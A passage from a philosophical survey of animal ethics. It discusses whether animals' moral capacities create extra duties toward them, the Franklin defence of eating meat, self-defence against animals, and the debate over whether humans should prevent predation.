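### A sow and a squealing piglet

Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst (2018), in *Animal Morality: What It Means and Why It Matters*, assume that Rowlands is right about moral subjects and ask what follows. They imagine a sow named Sustitia on an intensive farm. Her stall only has room for her to stand up and lie down. The slatted floor injures her legs and claws, and her low-fibre food gives her ulcers. Shortly before she gives birth, the farmer moves her into an even tighter crate for four weeks. In the first version of the story, Sustitia cares only about herself. These conditions harm her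 only because she suffers in them, so they would not harm her if she somehow enjoyed them.

In the second version, Sustitia also cares about the pigs around her. When one of them is in distress, she becomes distressed about it and feels an urge to comfort it. When a piglet squeals because a worker is docking its tail without pain relief, she wants to go to it, but her stall prevents her. Monsó and colleagues argue that the farm harms her in two ways. She suffers because other pigs are distressed, and she cannot act on her care, which they count as a harm beyond how bad it feels.

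The second harm relies on the capabilities approach, which Martha Nussbaum extended to animals. On this approach, how well a life is going depends on what the individual can do and be, and not only on how the individual feels. Nussbaum calls some capabilities basic, meaning that they are good in themselves and central to flourishing as a member of one's species. Moving about freely is basic for humans and many other animals, while critical reflection on planning one's life is basic for humans. Blocking or destroying a basic capability harms the individual who has it. Monsó and colleagues argue that sympathy is basic for Sustitia. It is central because all pigs in the story are born with it, and it is good because the piglet's distress really is bad and because caring for others is part of a good life. They assume Nussbaum's approach without defending it.

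Sustitia is also imaginary, and nobody knows whether real pigs are like her. Goumon and Špinka (2016) found that young pigs catch each other's distress, especially if they have experienced the same thing themselves, much like the rats in the lever study. But Anil and colleagues (1997) found no evidence that pigs became stressed when they witnessed the slaughter of other pigs. Even a pig that catches distress may only want the squealing to stop. If so, the farm harms her by distressing her, but not also by frustrating a moral concern for the other pigs.

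### Whether the second harm is really separate

An obvious objection is that being unable to help feels awful, so an account of well-being based only on feelings already counts it as a harm. Simoneau-Gilbert adds that a theory defining well-being as getting what one wants can also count it as a harm, because Sustitia wants to reach the piglet and cannot. On either theory, Sustitia's sympathy gives people more reason to object to the farm, without relying on Nussbaum's list.

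To separate the theories, Monsó and colleagues change the story twice. In one variation, Sustitia hears so much squealing that she gets used to it and stops caring. This is not far-fetched, since some rats in the early shock experiments reportedly got used to their neighbours' distress. In the other, a company has altered her as an embryo so that she cannot feel distress, and therefore cannot feel sympathy. That idea comes from a debate about blind chickens, which showed fewer signs of distress in crowded conditions. The theories then identify different harms:

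| Case | Feelings only | Getting what one wants | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustitia cannot reach the piglet | Distress, including frustration | Distress she wants to avoid, and a thwarted wish to help | Distress, and being unable to act on her care |
| She has stopped caring | Any pleasure in companions that she has lost | No wish to help left to thwart | Loss of her ability to care |
| She never could feel distress | Any pleasure in companions that she will miss | No wish to help to thwart | A life without the ability to care |

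The feelings-only account is stronger than it first appears, because a pig that stops caring about other pigs probably enjoys them less. But suppose the other pigs are nearly always in pain, so caring brings Sustitia little but misery. Anyone who counts only feelings must then say she is better off when she stops caring. Monsó and colleagues think the farm has harmed her further. Most people would say something similar about a nurse who stops minding when her patients suffer, even if she sleeps better. It is less clear that the loss is bad for the nurse herself, because much of what troubles us is that her patients lose her concern.

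The altered sow raises a further difficulty because she never had the ability she is missing, so saying that she has lost out requires comparing her with a normal pig. Carl Cohen used a similar comparison to explain why every human has rights. It was a poor reason to discount a pig's pain, but it is more plausible here, where it only helps decide what would make a pig's life better.

Under all of these theories, the first thing to do is to stop hurting the piglet. They differ on easier remedies, such as drugs. Rats given a drug that reduced their anxiety left their cagemates in the tube, and a similar drug might calm Sustitia. If the farmer used one, he would solve most of the problem on the feelings-only account but replace one harm with another on the capabilities account.

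Under the capabilities account, humans would also owe animals more than the absence of pain, such as stable groups in which to form attachments. Dairy farmers often regroup cows by milk yield and breeding stage, although cows prefer companions they have known for a long time. But more company is not always better. Ratuski and Weary (2021) found that mother rats with access to a loft chose to spend some time away from their pups.

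### Callous rats and foster cows

In *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them*, Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage (2023) accept that a broad account of welfare can cover distress and the lost pleasures of friendship. But they argue that we can still wrong animals when none of them feels worse, because care is valuable in itself. This builds on Wrage's earlier argument that animals can care morally without reflecting on their reasons.

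Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage give the example of research on callousness. Before the lever study, Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues damaged the amygdala in rats and made them less helpful, as a step toward an animal model of human callousness. They described rodents as a "cheap, convenient and ethically less controversial" alternative to monkeys. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage point out that such research makes sense only because rats normally care, and because people regard callousness as a condition worth curing. Doctors may want to cure callous people partly to protect everyone else, but people also pity someone who cannot love anybody, and it is hard to explain why the same loss would not matter at all to a rat.

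Their other main example is dairy farming. Most dairy farmers take calves from their mothers at birth, and mother and calf may call for each other for days. Some farmers now give two to four calves to a foster cow, who nurses them while their mothers go on producing milk for sale. The calves get some maternal care, and the farm gets a better image. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage object that the farmer is using the foster cow's care as a tool, and that the mothers still lose their calves.

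The second complaint is stronger than the first. Parents also use a nanny's care as a tool, which is acceptable when she agrees to the job and can leave. A foster cow can neither agree nor leave, but calves are probably better off with her than in isolation. The argument is therefore a reason to let mothers keep their calves, but not a reason to go back to rearing calves alone.

### Trust and betrayal

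Laboratory staff can train a macaque to hold out its leg for a blood sample, and they usually begin by winning its trust with scratching and treats. Agricultural researchers have tested whether stroking cattle makes them easier to handle at slaughter. The philosopher Steve Cooke argued in 2019 that people who win an animal's trust in order to exploit it betray the animal, and that this shows a serious flaw of character, whatever the animal's moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks the betrayal does further harm because it turns a relationship of care into a tool.

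Gentle training reduces fear, so anyone concerned only with the animal's feelings should welcome it. If the experiment will happen anyway, a trusting macaque is better off than a terrified one. Cooke's argument is therefore best read as an objection to the experiment rather than to the scratching.

Cooke's argument probably depends on the animal's status. A player who lures a chess computer into a trap betrays nobody, because the computer has nothing to lose. Deceiving a cow reflects badly on the farmer because she does have something to lose. If she didn't, Cooke would face the same problem as Kant, who condemned shooting an old dog only for what it does to the man who shoots it. But the cow does not have to be a moral subject. She only has to trust the farmer, which an animal with no concern for others could do.

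Simoneau-Gilbert gives moral capacities a larger role in what humans owe animals. In George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, the dog Gyp looks up at his master, Adam, waiting for his supper. If Adam had hit him with a ruler instead, Gyp would have felt the blow and also suffered because he expected better of Adam. This is plausible for a dog that has lived with someone for years. Cooke's argument about character can explain what is wrong with leading a calm cow to a painless death, but Simoneau-Gilbert's cannot, because the cow never finds out what was done to her.

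### Respect for moral subjects

Rowlands thinks people owe a form of respect to animals that act for moral reasons, because such animals can make the world better or worse. When Sustitia comforts a piglet, the world is briefly better, and it is good that the world contains someone who acts like this. Rain also makes the world better, but Sustitia acts out of concern for another animal.

Duane, the chimpanzee who killed Lola, acted from motives that Rowlands can call bad. Whether people owe Duane this respect depends on what kind of respect it is. If it is a kind of admiration, Duane deserves little of it. If people owe it to any animal with moral motives, as they owe each other respect regardless of merit, they owe it to Duane too. The second reading fits Rowlands's reason for the respect better, since Duane can also make the world better or worse.

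It is harder to say what this respect requires beyond not hurting animals. It would plausibly rule out making rats callous, even painlessly, because this destroys the ability that earns the respect. Simoneau-Gilbert suggests a more positive duty to help domesticated animals develop their moral capacities. Training a dog to be gentle with others, for example, would be good for both the dog and its neighbours.

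### Groups with norms of their own

If animals keep social norms, people may also have a duty not to break up the groups that sustain those norms. Zoos move animals between institutions for breeding, and wildlife managers relocate or kill them. Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage report that after elephants orphaned by culls killed rhinoceroses, policies shifted towards killing whole families. They object that such policies take elephant bonds seriously only because breaking them produces dangerous elephants. On a broad welfare account, the killing is also wrong because it deprives every elephant in the family of its future. A duty to protect groups adds more to that account in cases of relocation, where each animal might be just as healthy and well fed in its new home.

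A norm, however, deserves protection only because of what it does for the animals that live by it. Tolerance of infants protects the young, and familiar rules let a chimpanzee predict how its companions will react. But humans have no duty to keep a swarm of Mormon crickets marching, even if marching counts as a norm, and a chimpanzee norm of killing outsiders would hardly deserve protection. A duty to protect a group's norms therefore seems to rest on its members' interests, including their interest in staying together.

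### Citizens and sovereign nations

The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka go further and give animals political standing. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should be citizens of the communities they share with people, and that communities of wild animals should have sovereignty, like nations. As citizens, domesticated animals would take an active part rather than only receive kindness. A dog, for example, makes its preferences known, its owner adjusts, and the dog learns to adjust in return. Donaldson and Kymlicka later wrote for GLOBALCIT, an online forum on citizenship, that animals "are political beings with a right to politics", citing research on how animals make decisions together and limit conflict.

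In *Political Agency in Humans and Other Animals*, Pepper (2021) argues that animals are not political agents, because such agents must be able to try to affect institutions and to imagine a different political future. A dog that pulls toward the park can change its owner's route, but it has no view on the law that requires a leash. Pepper's standard explains why dogs are not given a vote, but it does not imply that their choices carry no weight. In *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey defend animals' right to some self-determination. In their view, a cat that struggles to get out of someone's arms gives that person a reason to let go.

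*Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* offers a way out of the dispute by distinguishing citizenship as membership in a community from citizenship as responsible political agency. Domesticated animals, like babies, can be citizens only in the first sense. This seems right, because a city can consider dogs' interests when it plans parks without supposing that dogs have political opinions. But it also means that evidence of moral capacities matters less to citizenship than Donaldson and Kymlicka's emphasis on agency suggests.

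Such evidence might matter more to whether wild animals should have sovereignty. Simoneau-Gilbert reports the philosopher Per-Anders Svärd's objection that human states deserve sovereignty partly because they make justice possible among their members, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka say that wild animals live outside the conditions of justice. Simoneau-Gilbert suggests that animals that return each other's favours may come closer to meeting those conditions. But chimpanzees that exchange grooming still have nothing like a court or a police force, so returning favours is a weak basis for sovereignty. A simpler reason to leave wild animals their territory is that they need it to live.

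### Ranking animals and blaming them

These arguments could also backfire for animals without moral capacities. If elephants have moral tasks too, Tibor Machan's reason for ranking humans highest would also move elephants up the ranking, but it would leave lizards at the bottom.

Monsó and colleagues reject such a ranking, writing that the caring Sustitia is not necessarily worse off than the self-absorbed one, only harmed in a different way. But if both suffer equally and the caring one is also harmed in another way, she is worse off. A laboratory choosing between rats and lizards would therefore have some reason to use lizards. That preference is acceptable if the lizards' pain still counts in full, so that the laboratory needs just as good a reason to cause it. It becomes a mistake when people ignore the lizards' pain because the additional harm is absent. The remark that rodents are less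 controversial than monkeys suggests how easily people can make this mistake.

Giving animals more protection for having greater moral capacities could also reward people for damaging those capacities. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised rhesus monkeys without mothers, and many of the females later ignored, abused or killed their own infants. It would be unreasonable to say that these monkeys deserved less protection because they cared badly for their infants.

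Delon worries that a reputation for wickedness could harm coyotes and wolves. But talk of moral animals might help dogs and elephants, since Piazza, Landy and Goodwin found that people give animals more moral standing when they seem benevolent. Delon does not conclude that researchers should deny animals moral capacities, because overlooking a real capacity can also lead people to mistreat them. He considers it an open question how attributing moral capacities to animals affects the way people treat them.

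None of the duties in this section requires blaming an animal. Sustitia can lose something when she cannot comfort a piglet, even if she is not responsible for anything she does. But a farmer who reads that wolves have a moral life, especially one who has just lost a lamb, may not distinguish having moral motives from being morally responsible.

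## Whether harm done by animals excuses harm done to them

A farmer who shoots a wolf for killing a lamb may feel that the wolf deserved it. People also point to killing by animals to defend the much more common practice of eating animals that have never attacked anyone. Benjamin Franklin did this in 1723, when he was 17, and later described it in his *Autobiography*. A book by Thomas Tryon, an English advocate of vegetable diets, had persuaded him to give up meat. *The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin (1818)* (Askin, 2024) recounts that Franklin agreed with Tryon that catching a fish was "a kind of unprovoked murder", because no fish had ever done people an injury that could justify killing it.

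On Franklin's first voyage from Boston, the crew caught some cod near Block Island. He had once loved fish, and the cod smelled very good in the frying pan. He hesitated until he remembered seeing smaller fish come out of the cods' stomachs. "If you eat one another," he thought, "I don't see why we mayn't eat you." He ate the cod, and afterward returned to a vegetable diet only now and then. Telling the story, he mocked his own reasoning, remarking that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since reason lets people find or make a justification for anything they want to do.

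Franklin argued that he could eat cod because cod eat smaller fish, then joked that a reasonable creature can find a reason for anything it wants to do. The joke does not refute his argument, since a hungry man can still reason well. But the argument was a poor reply to Tryon, who had objected to killing fish because they do people no injury, since the cod had injured only smaller fish.

Philosophers now call this argument the Franklin defence. Telfer (2004), in *‘Animals Do It Too!’*, distinguished five versions of it:

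- Might is right, so the strong may eat the weak.
- Animals deserve to be eaten because they eat one another.
- God intends people to eat animals.
- Eating animals is natural.
- It is inconsistent to condemn people for eating meat without also trying to stop animals from eating each other.

Telfer thought the claims about might and desert were easy to dismiss and the claim about God was theologically controversial. But she thought the claims about nature and consistency raised some difficulties for moral vegetarians, people who think eating meat is wrong.

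The claim that might is right would justify too much. If Franklin's strength gave him a right to eat the cod, a shark's strength would give it a right to eat Franklin, and a gang's strength would give it a right to rob him. Hardly anyone who uses the argument to defend eating fish accepts it as a defense of robbery.

Believers have better evidence that God permits eating meat. *Eating Animals*, a chapter in an ethics textbook, cites the passage in Genesis where God tells the survivors of the Flood that everything that lives and moves will be food for them. But earlier in Genesis God gives people and animals only plants to eat, and the prophet Isaiah foresaw a time when the lion would eat straw like the ox. A believer could therefore think that God tolerates meat eating for now without intending it. Permission to eat meat also need not cover every way of raising animals, and it would not depend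 on what the animals eat, so permission to eat cod would hold whether or not cod eat smaller fish.

### Whether a cod can deserve it

The claim that animals deserve to be eaten fails whether or not they are moral agents.

If animals are not moral agents, a lion does no wrong when it kills a gazelle, because it cannot consider whether to kill. A person can, so he cannot excuse killing an animal by citing the lion. Similarly, a toddler who walks out of a shop with a toy is not a thief, but that does not entitle her father to take one.

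Alward (2000), in *The Naïve Argument against Moral Vegetarianism*, denies that a creature must understand right and wrong in order to do wrong. He imagines a child, too young to know better, who tries to slit his sleeping father's throat. If the child succeeded, Alward thinks, he would have done something wrong, though nobody should blame him. Benatar (2001), in *Why the Naïve Argument against Moral Vegetarianism Really is Naïve*, replies by comparing lions to volcanoes. An eruption that kills people is a terrible event, but it would be odd to say that the volcano acted wrongly. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because lions, unlike volcanoes, want things and choose between them. But the Franklin defence gains nothing even if Alward is right, because a lion's killing would then be wrong, though blameless, and so a bad precedent for anyone who knows better.

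If some animals are moral agents, at least to a small degree, as Simoneau-Gilbert thinks, then some of their killings might be wrong. But one individual's wrongdoing does not entitle others to do the same, and if a wrongdoer forfeits some protection, nobody else forfeits it with him. A court may jail a burglar, but not everyone from his town. In *Other defenses of meat consumption*, a dialogue by the philosopher Michael Huemer, a meat eater says that animals cannot complain about being eaten because they eat each other. His vegetarian friend answers that humans kill each other too. The meat eater then limits his claim to individual killers, and has to find killers among the animals he eats.

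Few of the animals people eat have done harm that could excuse killing them. Cows eat grass. Chickens eat worms and insects if they get the chance, but most chickens raised for meat live indoors on maize and soya, and die at about six weeks old. Even if a worm's death matters morally, a chicken that eats one does nothing worse than a person who eats a chicken, so a principle that condemned the chicken would condemn the person too. Farmed salmon eat other fish, but mostly because people catch those fish and feed them to the salmon.

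A wolf is a better candidate for deserving harm, since it kills large mammals that can certainly suffer. But a wolf that stopped hunting would starve, so even if it were a moral agent it would have a good defence. The chimpanzee Duane did not need to kill Lola, so he had no such defence, yet nobody proposes eating him for it. If desert were what mattered, people would eat wolves and leave cows alone, but most people do the opposite.

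The argument still fails if animals are what Rowlands calls moral subjects, which can act from bad motives without being responsible. Alward mentions a sea lion that kills penguins for sport. Even if its motive is bad, it is hard to see how the sea lion could forfeit its protection through acts for which it is not responsible.

People nevertheless tend to grant less moral standing to harmful animals, as Piazza, Landy and Goodwin found in 2014. An animal's harmful disposition lowered its standing in people's eyes, while the mere ability to cause harm did not have the same effect. Concern for human safety did not fully explain the result. A reputation for aggression is a good reason to keep away from an animal, but it does not change how much a trap hurts the animal's leg. The finding may help explain why people tolerate cruelty to wolves, but not why they tolerate cruelty to hens, which few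 people regard as vicious.

### A bear on the path

If a grizzly charges a hiker and she can save herself only by shooting it, nearly everyone thinks she may. The bear is what philosophers, following Robert Nozick, call an innocent threat, one that endangers someone through no fault of its own. A man who attacks people during a psychosis is another example. The hiker's justification doesn't depend on whether bears are moral agents. Regan accepted that people may harm a child or a lion in self-defence, though neither can do wrong.

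Some philosophers doubt that people may kill innocent threats who are human. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that they may, because the person under attack has a right not to be killed, whether or not the attacker is to blame. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that an attacker who is not responsible for the danger is morally like a bystander, and that people may not kill bystanders to save themselves. Someone who agrees with Otsuka could still defend a hiker who kills an attacking bear by arguing that a person loses more by dying than a bear does, which many defenders of animals accept. Benatar, who takes no side, points out that one can consistently permit killing innocent threats to humans but not innocent threats to other animals.

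Self-defence has limits that the Franklin defence lacks. The hiker may not shoot the bear if pepper spray would stop it. Once it has left, she may not follow it and kill it out of revenge, though rangers might have to kill it if it keeps attacking people. Nor does its attack permit her to shoot another bear. Cows sometimes trample walkers too. A walker may do what she must to get away, but the attack gives the farmer no new reason to slaughter the rest of the herd.

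Philosophers also distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone with a justification did nothing wrong in the circumstances, while someone with an excuse did wrong but deserves little or no blame. The hiker who shot a charging bear was justified. If she had panicked and shot a bear that was only crossing the path, she would have had an excuse.

Hunger can justify killing too. Benatar discusses Inuit communities that could not survive on ice and snow without eating animals. He thinks a moral vegetarian can accept their hunting as regrettable but not wrong, though he adds that the communities would have a duty to stop once they could live without it. This justification does not depend on what the animal has done, so a starving hunter may kill a plant-eating caribou as well as a fish-eating seal.

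Necessity also explains the difference between lions and most shoppers better than moral agency does, because it would apply even if lions could reason about right and wrong. Alward objects that a lion kills repeatedly. If a gunman threatens to kill a woman unless she kills somebody else, we might forgive her for killing one innocent person, but surely not four. Benatar replies that this intuition comes from a case about human victims, and that Inuit who must hunt to survive are a better comparison. This is a good reply to people who already think a hunter may kill many caribou to stay alive. Those who disagree will have to say that the lion's survival does not justify killing so many animals, which many defenders of animals would accept as a sad fact about lions.

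*In praise of animals* suggests that in the eighteenth century people in most of the world faced a real dilemma between sparing animals and getting enough protein, whereas many people today can get it from plants. Franklin faced little of this dilemma, since he had given up meat in Boston and saved half his food money, which he spent on books.

### The appeal to nature

Many people defend eating meat as natural. In a 2015 paper, Piazza and colleagues asked Americans why they thought it was all right to eat meat. Between 83% and 91% of the answers were that it was natural, normal, necessary or nice. Necessity, usually for health, was the most common reason, and roughly a fifth of the answers were that it was natural. *Animal (De)liberation* (Deckers, 2016) analyses how staff, students and residents in Newcastle upon Tyne discussed the subject. Recurring themes included the idea that human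 bodies are designed for animal products and Franklin's idea that people may eat animals because animals eat each other.

"Natural" can mean several things in these answers. If it means that animals do it, then infanticide is natural, since langurs, gorillas and chimpanzees kill infants. If it means that people have an instinct for it, acting on the instinct still needs a justification. Animal Ethics' *The objection that eating animals is natural* argues that even if humans had an inborn urge to take advantage of the most vulnerable, the urge would not make this right. Many unnatural things are good. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics gives the example of technology that removes natural diseases.

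The appeal is stronger if "natural" means that people evolved to eat meat and cannot stay healthy without it. It then becomes an argument from necessity, which nutritional evidence can test. The US Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics concluded in 2025 that well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets can be nutritionally adequate for adults. Its statement did not cover pregnant or breastfeeding women, and vegans have to get vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified foods. Illness or low income also restricts what some people can eat. So necessity may justify eating meat for some people, but not for most people in rich countries.

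Another version of the argument is a bigger problem for vegetarians who love wild places. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold judged acts by whether they help preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the "biotic community", meaning the land and everything that lives on it. Predators help preserve it, and Leopold, a keen hunter, thought that people could partly replace wolves and other large predators where they had disappeared. A vegetarian who admires wolves for limiting deer numbers will find it hard to condemn a careful deer hunter for doing the same.

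An opponent of hunting can reply that the wolf has to eat the deer and the hunter does not. She can also object to Leopold's principle, as Regan did, because it seems to allow people to sacrifice any individual for the sake of the whole, including humans, who damage the whole more than any other species does. Even if the hunter wins this argument, it justifies only a small amount of venison. Farming replaces wild communities with fields and sheds, so Leopold's principle is more of an objection to most meat than a defence of it.

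### Whether people must protect the gazelle

The argument from consistency does not say that lions set an example. It says that vegetarians cannot live with the consequences of their own view. Lewis Gompertz, an early English campaigner for animals, accepted one of these consequences in 1824. According to Wikipedia's *Predation problem*, he wrote that he would try to frustrate any animal's attempt to kill another, though he added that this might be wrong. Most vegetarians do not try. Alward's final version of the argument makes use of this:

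1. If it is wrong for humans to kill animals for food, people ought to prevent lions from doing so when they can.
2. People have no duty to prevent lions from killing for food.
3. So it is not wrong for humans to kill animals for food.

Alward argues for the first step with the example of a child who has a knife near a sleeping father. People would take the knife away even though they wouldn't blame the child. He also jokes that vegetarians who insist on their view ought to kill their cats.

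Benatar answers that taking a knife from a child does not harm the child, whereas stopping a lion from hunting usually means killing it. He adds that people need not prevent everything bad. Many philosophers think it wrong to kill one person to save twenty, though they agree that twenty deaths are worse than one. Even when prevention is permissible, a duty not to harm is usually stricter than a duty to stop others from harming. Someone who refuses to mug people, for example, need not patrol the streets to stop muggers. This seems enough to defeat Alward's argument, because vegetarians can condemn slaughterhouses without taking on a duty to protect gazelles from lions.

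Even if lions are not moral agents, that does not settle what people should do about the gazelles they kill. If a gazelle's pain matters when a farmer causes it, it matters when a lion causes it. Raterman (2008), in *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, argues that compassionate people should lament predation even if they should not try to end it. People can call the killing bad without blaming the lion, just as they can regret a drought without blaming the weather.

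In *Food for Thought* (Rosinger and Singer, 1973), a reader asks Peter Singer whether people have a duty to stop lions from killing gazelles. Singer replies that lions can have no obligations because they cannot think morally about their conduct. In practice he would leave wildlife alone, because humans' record of reshaping nature suggests that they would cause more suffering than they prevented. But he thinks it would be right to interfere if people could be reasonably certain that doing so would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run. He adds that this conclusion follows from his general moral views, and that someone could reject speciesism and still deny that humans may impose their designs on other species.

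Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, thinks the implications are far more drastic. A lioness may have 20 cubs, a mouse 1,000 young and a cod a million or more. If their numbers stay about level, only one offspring on average survives to replace each parent, and the rest die, usually of hunger, cold, disease or predation. Sagoff concludes that most animal suffering happens in the wild, so anyone who wants to reduce suffering should start there. He suggests leaving out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heating dens, and feeding birds soya that looks and smells like worms. He argues that an environmentalist has to find these measures absurd but a follower of Singer does not, and he does not care whether readers take them as a serious programme or as a proof of absurdity.

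The numbers call for some caution because most of the dead are eggs and newly hatched fish, which may feel little or nothing. But many young mammals and birds die too, and Sagoff is right that a theory based on suffering gives no reason to ignore them. Singer can accept this and still reject the heated dens, because he has no confidence that they would work.

### Regan's answer and its critics

Sagoff directed the same objection at people who believe in animal rights. He argued that humans' basic rights require others to rescue them from starvation, not merely to refrain from starving them. If a gazelle has the same rights, it seems somebody should rescue her too.

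Regan tried to avoid this by basing the duty on injustice. Abbate (2016) explains in *How to Help when It Hurts* that, on Regan's view, justice requires people to help victims of rights violations. Only moral agents can violate rights, so a wolf does not violate the rights of a sheep, and the sheep has no claim of justice to be rescued. Regan concluded that wildlife managers should protect animals from human hunters and otherwise leave them alone.

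Regan's argument probably relies too heavily on the fact that predators are not moral agents. Jamieson (1990), in *Rights, justice, and duties to provide assistance*, criticised Regan for failing to explain when people must help and when they need not. *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan’s Rights Theory*, a set of teaching notes, summarises his objection that humans have a right to be rescued from avalanches, falling trees and grizzly bears, none of which can violate anyone's rights. Kapembwa (2018), in *Predation Catch-22*, imagines a doctor who finds a child bleeding badly. On Regan's principle, she would have to ask what caused the wound, because justice would require her to treat the child if a malicious adult did it but not if a rabid dog did.

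Carl Cohen used a similar contrast to argue that animals have no rights. *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives* (Simmons, 2009) discusses Cohen's example, in which a lioness is about to kill a baby zebra. Most people would not feel obliged to step in, but they would if she were about to kill a human baby. Cohen's explanation was that only the human baby has a right to life.

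In the 2004 preface to his book, Regan answered that people have a duty to save the child because children depend on adults to survive. Wild animals, he argued, have a competence of their own, which people respect by not interfering. Simmons objects that human adults are competent too, yet nobody would leave one to a lion. Kapembwa adds that a wildebeest in a lion's jaws is coping no better than a child would, and that people differ in how well they can deal with predators. If competence were the test, a lost Londoner's child would have a better claim to rescue from a hyena than the child of San hunters in the Kalahari.

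Regan's appeal to the competence of wild animals might still be a good reason to leave whole populations alone, because they generally manage without people and would lose much of their independence under human care. It is a bad reason to leave a particular animal to die. In *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012), Rainer Ebert and Tibor Machan suggest changing Regan's theory so that beings who are not moral agents can also violate rights. The theory could then explain why the child has a claim to rescue from the lion, but it would also make predation a matter of rights again, which Regan wanted to avoid.

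Simmons's own answer is ecological. If people stopped predators from hunting, the predators would starve, their prey would multiply and strip the vegetation, and other species would suffer. Protecting humans from lions does not have these effects, because lions do not normally depend on humans for food. He therefore thinks animals can have a right to life even though people should not try to save them from predators in the wild. But he thinks people should generally protect dogs, cats and farm animals, because these live apart from the wild.

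Alward had already raised a difficulty for answers of this kind. Few people would think it right to withhold medicine from a poor community, even if the medicine would cause the community to outgrow its food supply. Kapembwa objects instead that bad consequences may justify overriding a right but cannot show that nobody has it. Simmons could accept this, since he says only that the zebra's right to life does not always oblige others to save her.

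Ecology also cannot explain why someone should not chase off one lioness to save one zebra, since a single rescue would hardly affect the savannah. A simpler explanation is that the lioness would still be hungry and would soon kill another zebra, so the rescuer would mostly be choosing which zebra dies. Someone who saves a human baby may also be condemning a zebra, but most people think a human life matters enough to justify this. This can explain Cohen's contrast without denying that zebras have a claim to life, but only if their lives count for less than human ones. Singer and Regan both accept that death is usually a greater harm to a human than to another animal.

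### If people could end predation safely

McMahan (2010), in *The Meat Eaters*, asks what people should do without these practical obstacles. He imagines letting carnivorous species die out gradually and replacing them with herbivores, or altering their genes so that their descendants ate plants. He thinks trying this with present knowledge would be reckless, since herbivores might multiply until they starved. But if people could do it without causing more harm than they prevented, he thinks they would have a moral reason to.

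Critics say that deliberately causing predator species to die out would be playing God. McMahan replies that humans already drive species to extinction through carelessness, and that it is odd to object only when they act deliberately and for a moral reason. Some also say it would be against nature, but he argues that nature has no purposes, so a species is not sacred merely because it evolved.

McMahan's hardest opponents are people who value species for their own sake, and who would think a world without tigers worse even if no tiger suffered as the species died out. McMahan doubts that species can have this kind of value because biologists draw the boundaries between them partly for convenience. This argument is not decisive, since the boundary between two styles of painting is also vague and people can still reasonably want to preserve both. He makes a stronger point when he asks how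 much suffering the existence of tigers is worth, and people who admire tigers rarely have to bear that suffering themselves.

McMahan does not use this argument to excuse human meat eating. He thinks the reason not to cause harm is stronger than the reason to prevent it, so people should first stop tormenting and killing animals themselves. He also considers factory farms worse than predators, because a farm can make an animal miserable for her whole life, while a lion's victim usually suffers briefly.

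People who keep carnivores face a more immediate problem of consistency. Abbate describes a lioness called Sophia, who lives in a sanctuary after a circus declawed her and removed her canine teeth. She would starve in the wild, and she cannot live on plants. One real sanctuary in Colorado feeds its big cats and wolves about 8,500 pounds of meat a week, including beef, horse, poultry, mutton and pork. Somebody else kills the animals, but the sanctuary buys the meat, so it cannot claim that it has no part in this predation. Abbate argues that a guardian's duty can sometimes justify harming other animals to feed Sophia, but not breeding them as a renewable resource. Benatar suggests that people could at least avoid breeding more pet cats, since a cat that never exists loses nothing.

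People have already stopped one animal from eating others across most of a continent. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and other warm-blooded animals. From the 1950s, American scientists released huge numbers of sterilised males. Females usually mate only once, so those that mated with these males left no offspring. By the early 2000s the campaign had cleared the fly from the United States, Mexico and Central America as far as Panama, though it has since spread north again. No ecological collapse followed, but deer became much more numerous in Texas, partly because fewer fawns died.

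The screwworm fly survives in South America, and new genetic methods might drive it extinct. In 2025, Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues considered this possibility in *Science*, along with the extinction of a mosquito that spreads malaria and the removal of invasive rodents from islands. They concluded that deliberately eliminating a species might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Screwworms are an unusually easy case, because the larvae cause agony and probably feel little themselves. Lions are a harder case, because a lion can suffer as much as the zebra it kills and has cubs to feed.
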